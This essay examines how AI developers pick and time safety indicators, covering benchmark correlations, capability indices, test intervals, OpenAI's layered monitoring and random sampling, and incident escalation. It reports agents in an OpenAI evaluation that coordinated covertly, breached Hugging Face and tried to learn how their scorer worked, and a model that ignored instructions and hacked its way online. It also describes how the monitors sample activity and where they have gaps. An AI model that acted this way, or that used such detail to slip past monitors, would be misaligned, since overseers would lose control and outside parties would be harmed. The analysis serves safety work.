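Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank AI models. It used rank correlation, which is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The median across pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. For pairs in the same category, such as two maths tests, it was 0.79, and for pairs in different categories it was 0.68. (Epoch's write-up swaps these two figures in one place, but they are close either way.)

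*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found a similar pattern on a leaderboard where one organisation runs all the tests in the same way. Across 12 benchmarks and 96 configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting), the average correlation was 0.79, and every pair of benchmarks correlated positively.

Psychologists see the same pattern in people, and in 1904 Charles Spearman proposed that a single general factor lies behind performance on different mental tests. To look for such a factor in AI, researchers add up each model's benchmark scores, weighting the benchmarks so that the sum accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. This sum is called the *first component*, and in Zhu's data it accounts for 79.4% of the variation.

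In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for only about half of the variation in scores. Epoch used more varied benchmarks and filled in many missing scores using similar models, while Zhu kept only configurations with a score on all 12 tests. Measurement error may also lower the figure. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 models on another leaderboard and described such scores as substantially noisy. So the size of the general factor depends a good deal on which models and benchmarks researchers include.

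Epoch AI offers two explanations for the common component, and benchmark scores would look much the same under either. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so a developer that raises it improves the model at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on them all at once because customers want them all.

The difference matters for dangerous abilities because developers have no commercial reason to train a model to help with biological weapons. In the deep world, that ability would improve along with the model's other abilities. In the contingent world, it would improve only as far as the skills developers train on purpose support it, so general scores would be a much weaker guide to it.

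Epoch sees slight evidence for the contingent world in a second, smaller component. Models that score high on it are good at acting as agents but weak at vision and advanced maths. A colleague recognised this as a description of Anthropic's Claude models, so the component is called "Claudiness". It is only borderline significant, but it fits Anthropic's known focus on coding.

### How Epoch computes its Capabilities Index

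Epoch's index combines many benchmarks into one number per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which puts models and benchmarks on the same scale:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If *α* is 2, a model half a unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and a model half a unit below it should score 27%.

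A computer then searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The method can still compare two models that have no benchmark in common, as long as results from other models link their benchmarks.

The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It scores a model only if the model has results on at least four benchmarks, and by June 2026 it was using 41.

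The index predicts most scores fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 40 results, it accounted for 81% of the variation on average. Ho and colleagues also compared it with METR's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. The index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with 62% for a typical single benchmark, so combining tests helps.

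Some results depart from the common pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the index predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Epoch's correlations between the index and single benchmarks range from 0.46 to 0.96, even though those benchmarks are among the index's inputs.

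Ho and colleagues accept that no single number can capture everything a model can do. Their result also depends on which benchmarks are in the collection, and these lean towards maths and reasoning. Splitting one benchmark into two would make it count about twice as much.

The index may be more useful for measuring the pace of progress, which is part of Anthropic's threshold for automated research. When Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the speed of progress, their method usually detected it within two or three months. But it also wrongly detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations of steady progress. In the real data, they found that progress had sped up 1.95-fold from April 2024. Even a genuine acceleration in the index would not show whether AI had caused it.

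### Predicting an ability from other abilities

One way to test whether a few indicators can stand in for unmeasured ones is to hide a benchmark's scores and try to predict them from the others. Zhu did this for four benchmarks meant to resemble paid professional work. A simple average of a model's other eleven scores accounted for 77% of the variation in the hidden one. Using three factors instead of the average raised this to 81%, but the improvement reversed with a different family of prediction methods. With the simple average, the typical error was still almost half a standard deviation.

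A developer trying to predict an untested danger has a harder task than Zhu did. When Zhu hid one of the four work benchmarks, the other three stayed among the predictors, and Zhu notes that hiding all four at once would have been a stronger test. A developer who has never tested a model on anything like weapons work has no closely related benchmarks to predict from.

Almost any two benchmarks will correlate if the models span enough years, because a model from 2026 beats one from 2019 on nearly everything. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half the variation in the leading factor. Adjusting for date reduced that factor's share of what the benchmarks have in common from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the sample was too small to establish the size of the drop. The overall correlations may therefore overstate how well general scores predict the differences between two models released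 in the same month.

A general index can largely omit a domain such as cybersecurity. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the general index includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch added 34 to build a separate cyber index. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has a score on the cyber index but none on the general one.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) used the cyber index to place the released version of Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch did not compare this lead with the model's general ability, so the result does not show whether hacking had advanced more than the model's other abilities. The lead is still a reason for a developer to measure hacking directly.

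Even the cyber index covers some hacking skills much better than others. Most of its benchmarks test whether a model can exploit a known flaw, and Epoch found a clear jump in that skill. Epoch could not tell how much better Mythos Preview was at finding unknown flaws, because models had already saturated the public benchmarks for that. Companies using the model reported many more flaws than before, but they had also started spending much more to look for them.

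Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get low index scores despite being very capable in their own field. A general score would therefore be a poor way to decide whether a model built for biology needs a biology test.

### What a correlation of 0.8 leaves open

A correlation of 0.8 sounds high, and it is close to the average in Zhu's data. Suppose that an indicator correlates at 0.8 with an ability nobody has measured. Put both on a scale where the average model is at 0 and the standard deviation is 1, and assume that both follow a bell curve. For a model with a given score on the indicator,

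expected ability = *r* × score

spread around it = √(1 − *r*²)

where *r* is the correlation. A model that scores 1 has an expected ability of 0.8, with a spread of 0.6. An ability of 2 is two spreads above that expectation, since (2 − 0.8) / 0.6 = 2, and the chance of exceeding it is about 2.3%.

An untested model picked at random also has a 2.3% chance of an ability above 2. The score of 1 raises the expected ability but narrows the uncertainty around it, and with these numbers the two effects cancel out. A developer worried about abilities above 2 therefore learns nothing from the result. The table gives the chance for other scores and correlations.

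| Score on the indicator | Chance that the ability exceeds 2, if *r* = 0.5 | If *r* = 0.8 | If *r* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.04% | Almost zero |
| 1 | 4.2% | 2.3% | 0.04% |
| 2 | 12% | 25% | 37% |

Suppose models become dangerous at an ability of 2, and the developer sets its trigger at a score of 2. With a correlation of 0.8, the trigger would catch only about 43% of the dangerous models. Lowering it to a score of 1 would catch about 92%, but it would then fire for 16% of all models, and roughly seven in eight of those would be false alarms.

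These figures also assume that the relationship is the same for extreme models as for ordinary ones. If nobody has measured an ability, nobody can check that assumption, and the 0.8 itself would be a guess.

Adding more tests helps less than one might expect. If each of *n* tests has an error of the same size, and the errors correlate at *r* with one another, then averaging the tests leaves this share of one test's error variance:

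(1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) / *n*

Averaging ten equally noisy tests leaves 10% of a single test's error variance if their errors are independent, but 55% if every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, averaging a hundred tests still leaves 50.5%, which is slightly worse than the 50% left by averaging two tests with independent errors.

Different AI tests often err for the same reason. Poor elicitation lowers every score, and so does a model that deliberately underperforms. Written biology questions all leave out manual skill, so ten more of them would probably not have predicted the results of the novice trial much better. A laboratory trial is expensive, but its errors come largely from other sources, such as the small number of participants. For a developer with a fixed budget, one test of a very different kind may be more useful than many similar ones.

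### Ability and inclination

So far the unmeasured quantity has been a *capability*, which is something a model can do, rather than a *propensity*, which is something it tends to do. A model that can attack a computer network may do so only when asked, or it may try whenever an attack would help it finish a task.

Matteucci, Avin and colleagues (2023), in *AI Systems of Concern*, argue that the greatest danger comes from high capability combined with "Property X", their name for a cluster of traits that includes agent-like behaviour, long-range planning and an understanding of how to influence outcomes. They think developers could build very capable AI with little Property X, just as a country can generate a lot of electricity with low carbon emissions.

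As an illustration, they rated several systems themselves. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, got "none/low", although it is extremely good at its job. Gato, which could play games and control a robot arm but was not outstanding at most tasks, got "high". By these ratings, a system's capability does not necessarily match its level of Property X.

But Matteucci and colleagues also expect capability and Property X to reinforce each other. A more capable model is likely to understand the world better, which might make it better at strategy and more inclined to seek power. The researchers propose using signs of high capability to decide which systems regulators should examine for Property X. Capability tests would then be useful even if they cannot measure propensity. The examination for Property X is the weak point, because in 2023 nobody had defined the property precisely enough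 to measure it.

There is little measured evidence on how capability relates to propensity. On an airline benchmark that Kirgis and colleagues examined, two models with similar scores differed in how easily customers could talk them into breaking the rules. This one pair shows that equal capability does not guarantee equal behaviour, but not that capability and propensity are unrelated in general. Propensity can also distort a capability score, as when a model scores low on a cyber test because it declined to attack.

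If a developer has good evidence that a model cannot do something, it can worry less about whether the model would try. Once the model can do it, the developer needs evidence about how the model behaves, and rare behaviour is hard to catch in a test. If a model attempted something forbidden in one of every 10,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks would have about a 90% chance of missing the behaviour, but a million tasks in ordinary use would include about 100 attempts.

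### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack lasted from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and on July 20 OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out.

METR investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents were supposed to be working in isolation, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. OpenAI later paused some of its training.

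Indicators of cyber ability had given some warning that agents could attack a company. OpenAI's framework had thresholds for cybersecurity, and in June Epoch AI had placed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead of the cyber trend. Skilled people had also used Claude to break into real organisations the year before. But these indicators concerned attacks that people had asked for, so they were little help in judging whether agents would attack an outside company without being asked.

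The closest indicator of that in OpenAI's published framework was the research category for models that get around safety mechanisms, which could not trigger a High or Critical response. None of the framework's categories covered what hundreds of agents might do together. OpenAI may have had unpublished internal tests of group behaviour, but as long as its staff believed the agents were isolated, they had little reason to think such tests mattered.

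That belief matters a lot when someone extrapolates from one agent to many. Suppose an agent working alone has a one-in-1,000 chance of starting an attack. Among 1,200 isolated agents, there is about a 70% chance that at least one will start, but the expected number is only 1.2. If the agents can communicate, the first one can recruit others, and hundreds could take part. Testing a single agent more thoroughly would improve the one-in-1,000 estimate but provide no information about recruitment.

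Engineers who study system safety treat safety as an *emergent* property, meaning that it depends on how a system's parts interact, so harm can occur even when every part works as intended. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) looked for this perspective in research on AI ethics. They collected 791 measures from 257 papers and recorded which parts of a system each one assessed. Of these measures, 57.3% assessed the model, 42.6% its output, and 25.4% the interaction between users and the output, with some covering more than one part. Few measures took account of interactions across the system.

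These papers show that measuring parts separately was well established before large groups of agents became common. They date from 2023 or earlier and mostly concern fairness, transparency, privacy and trust, so they are not evidence about how companies test agents today.

### Failures that look like normal operation

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) defines the situation in which a system is failing and no measurement reveals it. A measure is blind to a type of failure if its readings during the failure look the same as those from a healthy system and no other signal exposes the difference. The failure is detectable if at least one measure in use gives an abnormal reading.

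Bajaj calls blindness *incidental* if the available data would reveal the failure but nobody has set up the right measure, and *structural* if no measure based on those data could reveal it. The blindness in the Hugging Face incident looks incidental, because the agents left thousands of messages that investigators could later read.

One of Bajaj's examples is a bug in TRL, an open-source library for training language models. The code used an average over a sequence instead of a separate value for each token, which made part of the training calculation wrong. The usual training measurements still looked normal, and a contributor found the mistake by comparing the code with a published specification. Bajaj calls the bug a case of structural blindness, but also lists checking the values for individual tokens as a way to detect it. If the training run already had those values, the blindness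 was incidental by Bajaj's definition.

In another example, from a study that Bajaj cites, a system's accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five rounds of evaluation while the diversity of its answers fell by a factor of 6.5. Someone tracking only accuracy would have missed the drop in diversity.

To find out how common such failures are, Bajaj classified 36 public incidents and labelled 19 of them (53%) "silent", meaning that no monitoring alert went off and people discovered the problem through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. The paper's abstract refers to 50 real incidents, but 14 of those are composites that Bajaj constructed and correctly excluded from the 53%.

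The incidents came from court papers, regulatory filings, academic papers, company reports and the press. This selection distorts the percentage in both directions. If monitoring catches a failure early and staff fix it, the case is unlikely to reach a court or a newspaper, so the sample probably contains too few detected failures. The sample also omits failures that nobody has discovered, all of which are silent. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so the 53% describes only these incidents, not AI failures in general.

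The labels raise further doubts. Bajaj alone decided which incidents were silent. A second person checked the type of failure in 20 incidents and agreed on all of them, but apparently did not check whether the failures were silent. Five of the 19 silent incidents are failures of evaluation itself, which Bajaj treats as silent by definition. Excluding that category leaves 14 of 31, or 45%. Bajaj also describes the incidents as failures of large language models, but the sources include the inquiry into Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, which dates from 1999.

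Most of these cases involve ordinary products, such as a chatbot that invented a refund policy, rather than the severe dangers that frontier safety frameworks cover. They still show that the people running a system can miss harmful failures, since a few solid examples are enough to establish that. Estimating how often this happens would require a sample that does not depend on publicity. A developer could introduce known faults into a test system and measure what share its monitoring catches.

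## When and where should the indicator be measured?

A test result describes a model as it was on the day of the test. By the next test, the developer may have a much more capable one, so the trigger has to leave room for growth in between. If ability doubles every *d* months and tests are *T* months apart, ability grows between two tests by a factor of

2^(*T*/*d*)

Suppose a developer tracks the length of task a model can complete, measured in human working time, and believes that a model becomes dangerous once it can do 40-hour tasks. If that length doubles every four months and the developer tests every six months, it grows by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, between tests. The trigger must therefore be set at about 14 hours, because a model that just missed it at one test could reach 40 hours by the next.

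### How large a buffer?

The best-known doubling times come from METR's time horizon, which measures task length in this way but is unreliable for the most capable models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with about seven months for 2019 to 2025. In May, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months, based on the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time instead of METR's usual 50%. The table shows how much ability would grow between tests.

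| Doubling time | Tests every month | Every 3 months | Every 6 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 1.3× | 2.0× | 4.1× | 17× |
| 4 months | 1.2× | 1.7× | 2.8× | 8× |
| 7 months | 1.1× | 1.3× | 1.8× | 3.3× |

A developer that tests twice a year needs a buffer of a factor of 1.8 or 4.1, depending on which of METR's two figures it believes. The buffer must also cover the time the developer needs to respond. If stronger security takes two months to build after the trigger fires, the buffer has to cover eight months instead of six. If the indicator doubles every four months, this raises the buffer from 2.8 to 4, so the trigger for 40-hour tasks would have to fire at 10 hours.

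The formula assumes steady growth, but new models raise ability in jumps. Epoch AI placed Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber ability. If that ability was doubling every four months, a seven-month lead multiplies it by about 3.4, on top of the ordinary growth since the last test, so a buffer of 2.8 would have been too small.

Anthropic's first policy defined a sixfold buffer in *effective compute*, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms, but Anthropic could not verify the buffer. In October 2024, it admitted that it had not designed the tests for one domain to establish the buffer, and had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions later.

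In the same update, Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six so that staff would not have to rush elicitation. Some earlier tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. But if ability doubles every four months, it grows 1.7-fold in three months and 2.8-fold in six. The longer interval is therefore worthwhile only if rushed testing would have understated the model's ability by a factor of more than about 1.7. Anthropic thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low, which weakens the argument for waiting longer.

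A developer can also schedule tests by growth in computation. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template that smaller developers can adapt, requires a new test when a model has at least four times the effective compute of the last one tested, and at least every six months. The six-month deadline matters because developers can improve a model after training, for example with better tools, without adding much computation. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, a fourfold increase would take about seven and a half months, so the six-month deadline would usually come first.

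### Cheap tests first

Testing often is easier if most of the tests are cheap. METR's template is for developers whose models are well behind the most capable ones, and it lets them put off expensive tests for dangerous abilities until cheaper measurements suggest a need. Three conditions have to hold:

- the model scores below set thresholds on general benchmarks of knowledge, maths and programming
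- it scores below set thresholds on quick benchmarks related to weapons, hacking and AI research
- the developer has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data

If any condition fails, the developer must start the thorough tests. METR leaves the thresholds blank for each developer to fill in, but provides scores for comparison. On a set of questions about laboratory procedures, human experts scored 79%, OpenAI's o1-preview 73.1% and GPT-4o 57.4%. METR wants the threshold to be well below such scores because it regards simple benchmarks as only a rough proxy for dangerous abilities.

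A low threshold makes sense for a screening test because a false alarm only leads to another test. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, the test detects 80% of the 50 dangerous ones and gives a false alarm for 10% of the other 950. Suppose that this test is expensive, and that a cheap screen flags 48 of the dangerous models and 300 of the harmless ones.

| Per 1,000 models | Expensive test for all | Cheap screen first |
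|---|---|---|
| Expensive tests needed | 1,000 | 348 |
| Dangerous models detected | 40 | 38 |
| False alarms | 95 | 30 |

The developer avoids almost two-thirds of the expensive tests but misses about two additional dangerous models. These figures are invented and based on the assumption that the two tests make unrelated mistakes. If both tests wrongly flagged the same harmless models, the screen would remove fewer false alarms.

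The screen's weak point is that nobody further examines the models that pass it. The condition about training data requires no testing, but it catches specialised biology models that the general benchmarks could miss.

METR suggests that a developer publish two scores for each dangerous ability once it begins the thorough tests. If a model scores below the *early warning threshold*, the developer is confident that it lacks the ability. The *hazardous capability indicator* is the developer's best estimate of how a model that has the ability would score. If the two scores were 40% and 75%, the developer could not say whether a model that scored 60% had the dangerous ability.

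The right first response to such a result is often to pause and test further. If the alarm turns out to be false, the developer can end the pause within days, but it cannot recover money and time spent on unnecessary protections. A better test may also show which protections would help.

The developer may then design the new test with a result already in mind, because it wants to release the model and the old test blocks the release. Even honest staff may find flaws in the old test more readily after a model has crossed its threshold than before. If developers routinely replace tests in this situation, the original threshold does little to constrain them.

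They can reduce this problem by deciding in advance who will review a new test, which work stops in the meantime and how long the pause can last before the stronger protections become due. METR's template sets such a deadline for security. If the developer cannot confirm within four weeks of starting the thorough tests that its security matches the model's abilities, it halts frontier development until it can. The developer also submits its test report to an internal committee and an outside organisation, and they decide which abilities it has ruled out.

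### Before release can be too late

Frontier safety frameworks commonly state when tests will take place, and METR gives before deployment, during training and after deployment as examples. The timing of a test affects what the developer can learn from it and what may already have gone wrong by then.

| Point of measurement | What the developer can observe | What may already have happened |
|---|---|---|
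| During training | Scores of unfinished versions; attempts to leave the closed environment | Harm from the training run itself |
| Before internal use | A nearly finished model under test conditions | Theft of the model, or an escape during training |
| Before release | The finished model together with its safeguards | Sabotage or attacks from inside the company |
| After release | What the model does with real users and tools | Misuse by customers |

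Testing a model before release is convenient because the model is complete and a bad result can still stop the launch, but it is too late for dangers that can arise without customers using the model. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes two incidents that OpenAI disclosed within days of each other in July 2026, both involving models that the public could not use. One was the attack on Hugging Face. In the other, a model ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them publicly. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared such cases to a new aircraft that crashes during a test flight and hits people who were not passengers.

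Transformer adds that researchers often work with versions of a model that lack the released product's safeguards, which makes theft or misuse by an insider more dangerous. A developer that first tests for these dangers shortly before release has already faced them for weeks or months.

Testing before internal use can miss failures because test conditions differ from ordinary work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to work on its own for very long periods. During limited internal use, staff saw failures that the existing pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on these failures, added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions, and then restored limited access.

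OpenAI concludes that developers should combine tests with a limited, monitored deployment that they can pause or reverse. A few employees use the model before millions of customers do, so early use becomes a further stage of testing. This approach works well for failures that show up quickly and do little damage. A model capable of attacking other companies can do serious harm even in a limited deployment, so developers need stronger evidence before they deploy it at all.

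In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed an even earlier decision point. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that AI can soon match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

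After release, a developer can learn from far more use than any test could simulate. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents as evidence for its risk assessments. In response to what it learns, a developer can restrict the service or withdraw the model if it runs the model on its own servers, but not if it has published the weights.

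### What OpenAI monitors at each stage

Before July 2026, OpenAI focused its monitoring on internal use of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement-learning runs, which it considered its riskiest work. But the attack on Hugging Face began in internal cybersecurity evaluations, where the company had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report.

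OpenAI later replayed the agents' recorded behaviour with its newer monitors running. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first left their closed environment, and more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI ran this reconstruction itself, already knowing what kind of attack to look for, and Diario TI found no published independent validation. The result still suggests that monitoring in the right place could have given OpenAI time to act.

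OpenAI watches for different things in each of the three stages it described in November. During research, it trains frontier models without live internet access. If a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the work stops automatically, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

During internal use, employees can give a model more access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, OpenAI mainly guards at this stage against models that get around security restrictions, take data out of the company or send sensitive information to unauthorised destinations. Once outsiders use the model, OpenAI monitors only part of the activity for misaligned behaviour.

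An internet connection is a clear warning sign in a training environment that should have none. In internal use, where models go online as part of their work, a monitor has to judge what the model is doing with the connection. The indicator therefore becomes harder to interpret as the model gets closer to ordinary use.

OpenAI's monitoring system is another form of staged testing, except that it runs continuously:

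- **Activation probes** are small programs that look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible, even at the cost of false alarms.
- **An AI reviewer** reads the agent's recent conversation, its written reasoning and its use of tools.
- **An investigating agent** reconstructs the case from the full history and can run code to check what happened.
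- **A further automated investigation**, for sensitive work, compares the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* adds that OpenAI's frontier training runs and internal use of Codex, its coding agent, skip the probes and go straight to the AI reviewer. The reviewer checks them at the end of each turn and whenever an agent condenses its earlier work to free up memory. Because a turn can be long, OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

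OpenAI also has a rule for responding to alerts about likely violations of critical security boundaries. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the rule, from August, expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. The activity should therefore stop if staff are still unsure, whereas a rule that required proof of danger would let it continue while they investigated.

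Since early November, OpenAI has had a system called Control Room that carries out such a stop. In *Stopped in 35 secs*, Raj (2026) explains that every research job has an identification number, which the software running the model checks before producing more output. To stop a job, a monitor cancels its number, and the output ends within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, all jobs lose permission to continue. OpenAI also requires every research job that uses agents to have an approved safety case.

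In a real escape in September, OpenAI's monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. Even with Control Room in place, most of the delay in a case like this would come from noticing the problem and deciding what it means. An automatic stop removes the need for a person to decide, which is reasonable for an indicator as clear as a forbidden internet connection, but it would interrupt a lot of harmless work if ambiguous behaviour could trigger it.

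Outsiders should soon know more about how well the monitoring works. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess both alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Apollo Research, another testing organisation, will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.

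### How much does a clean sample prove?

A company whose models handle millions of tasks cannot have people read every transcript, so it may check a random sample. Suppose that reviewers read *n* transcripts and find nothing wrong. If a share *p* of all transcripts contains bad behaviour, the chance of a completely clean sample is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

The chance that all *n* sampled transcripts are clean falls to 5% when the true rate of bad transcripts, *p*, is about 3/*n*. A clean sample of *n* transcripts therefore gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. After 10,000 clean transcripts, the rate could still be 0.03%. At that rate, a model that performs a million tasks a day would produce 300 bad transcripts daily.

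The limit is higher if reviewers miss bad transcripts. If they recognise only half of the bad ones they read, finding none in 10,000 transcripts gives a limit of 0.06%. The limit also rises if the transcripts resemble one another. Ten thousand transcripts from 100 nearly identical jobs may provide little more evidence than 100 independent ones, which would put the limit closer to 3%.

A developer may care less about the average rate than about catching a particular danger. If *k* bad events occur and reviewers check a random share *s* of all activity, the chance that they see at least one is

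1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*

| Share of activity reviewed | One event | Ten events | 100 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 26% | 26% | 95% | Almost 100% |

If ten dangerous events occurred, a 1% random sample would miss all of them about 90% of the time. Random sampling often misses rare problems, though it reveals common ones well, and many of the dangers in frontier safety frameworks would need to happen only once to cause severe harm.

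OpenAI sends its AI reviewer a random 5% of the activity that its probes do not flag. Diario TI reports that the company is still evaluating whether the probes recognise unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. If the probes missed ten bad transcripts, the sample would have about a 40% chance of including at least one. If they missed 100, it almost certainly would. The sample can therefore show that the probes are missing many bad transcripts, but it offers little protection against a single attack that gets past them.

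A developer is more likely to catch rare bad events if it checks risky activity more closely. Suppose ten bad events occur in a million transcripts, eight of them among the 10,000 transcripts from agents with access to hacking tools. If the developer has enough staff to read 10,000 transcripts and chooses them uniformly at random, it has a 10% chance of seeing any of the ten. If it instead spends 9,000 of those reviews on the agents with hacking tools, it will almost certainly see at least one.

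This depends on knowing where the risk is. OpenAI had concentrated on the work it considered most dangerous, but the attack came from an area its monitors did not cover. The remaining 1,000 reviews are therefore worth spreading randomly over everything else. They are unlikely to catch a rare event, but they can show that a kind of work assumed to be safe regularly goes wrong.

### Incidents as indicators

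Incidents are another possible indicator. They occur outside the artificial conditions of a test, but by the time a developer can count them, some of the harm may already have occurred. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) propose eight criteria for deciding when an incident calls for an international response. Assessors go through the criteria in order, beginning with whether AI was a cause. They use the answers to decide whether to *escalate* the incident for international coordination, issue an *alert* so that others can prepare, or *discard* the incident.

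Three events lead to escalation even if nobody has yet been harmed: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft or escape of a model's weights, and loss of control by the developer. This rule is modeled on public health, where World Health Organization regulations require countries to report even a single case of smallpox. The attack on Hugging Face would probably have counted as a loss of control.

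The researchers argue that existing laws often apply too late. By their reading, California's SB 53 counts the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if death, injury or property damage follows. The developer can see the theft but usually cannot see what the thief does next. Other harms fall below the legal thresholds because each case is small. SB 53's thresholds are more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or property losses above $1 billion, so a breach that harmed 10,000 users less severely might not qualify.

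Another of the eight criteria therefore groups incidents that share a cause. At its peak, the image generator in xAI's Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. Gomez and colleagues would rate a single image 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, but the whole series 4 or 5. European financial regulation already requires banks to combine related computer failures. It also uses intermediate thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients or a disruption of more than 24 hours.

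When Gomez and colleagues applied their criteria to ten incidents, they escalated five, issued alerts for two and discarded three. The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events, such as the espionage campaign that used Claude. The results for gradual harm are less clear. They list the Grok images and psychological harm to chatbot users as escalated, which requires a severity of at least 4, but neither case reached 4 in any single category of harm when they used a scale with numerical definitions. Ten incidents are too few to estimate how often the criteria would fail, and other assessors might have judged them differently.

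Some harms have no clear beginning or end. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If any such case triggered escalation, the company would be escalating constantly. Gomez and colleagues recommend *tolerance-based monitoring*, which banks use for fraud. A company establishes a normal level and responds when the rate, severity or spread of harm changes abnormally.

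The tolerance has to allow for chance. If a company normally records four serious incidents a month, independent of one another, it will record eight or more in about one month in 20 even if nothing has changed. A trigger at eight would then have a 47% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Raising the trigger to ten would reduce that to about 9%, but it would miss smaller increases.

Changes in reporting are harder to allow for. In September, OpenAI disclosed six more safety incidents and began to introduce a new process for employees to report problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). If the number of reports rises after such a change, the models may be behaving worse, or employees may be reporting a larger share of the problems they see. Using the raw count as a trigger would also give employees a reason to report less. A developer could instead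 compare incidents found by the same monitors on the same kind of work.

Gomez and colleagues point out that developers see most of the early signs of danger and have the least reason to report them. They want mandatory reporting, shared definitions and data combined across companies. Without these, each developer would set its own baseline, and one could treat as normal a level of harm that another considered an emergency.

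### When the same alarm goes off every time

The number of alarms can also mislead. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) planted errors in invented company accounts to see what monitoring would reveal. An AI system processed 120 sets of documents in 220 runs. For 100 of the companies, one set was clean and another contained a single planted error, such as a wrong total.

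Because of a basic fault, the system read every document as an invoice, including bank statements and shipping papers. One monitor detected the resulting problems in every run and raised about 46 alarms each time. Two other monitors went off in only 41% of runs, usually with a single alarm. To compare the monitors, the researchers divided the standard deviation of the number of alarms per run by its average, which gave 0.02 for the first monitor and 1.25 for the other two.

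None of these patterns distinguished the documents with planted errors from the clean ones. An alarm that goes off every time can help an engineer find a permanent fault, but it cannot show whether today's run is worse than yesterday's. When an alarm goes off in 41% of runs, a single run without it is weak evidence that the underlying problem is gone. If runs were independent, an unfixed problem would still produce five in a row without an alarm about 7% of the time, so a developer might need six or more to be reasonably confident of a fix.

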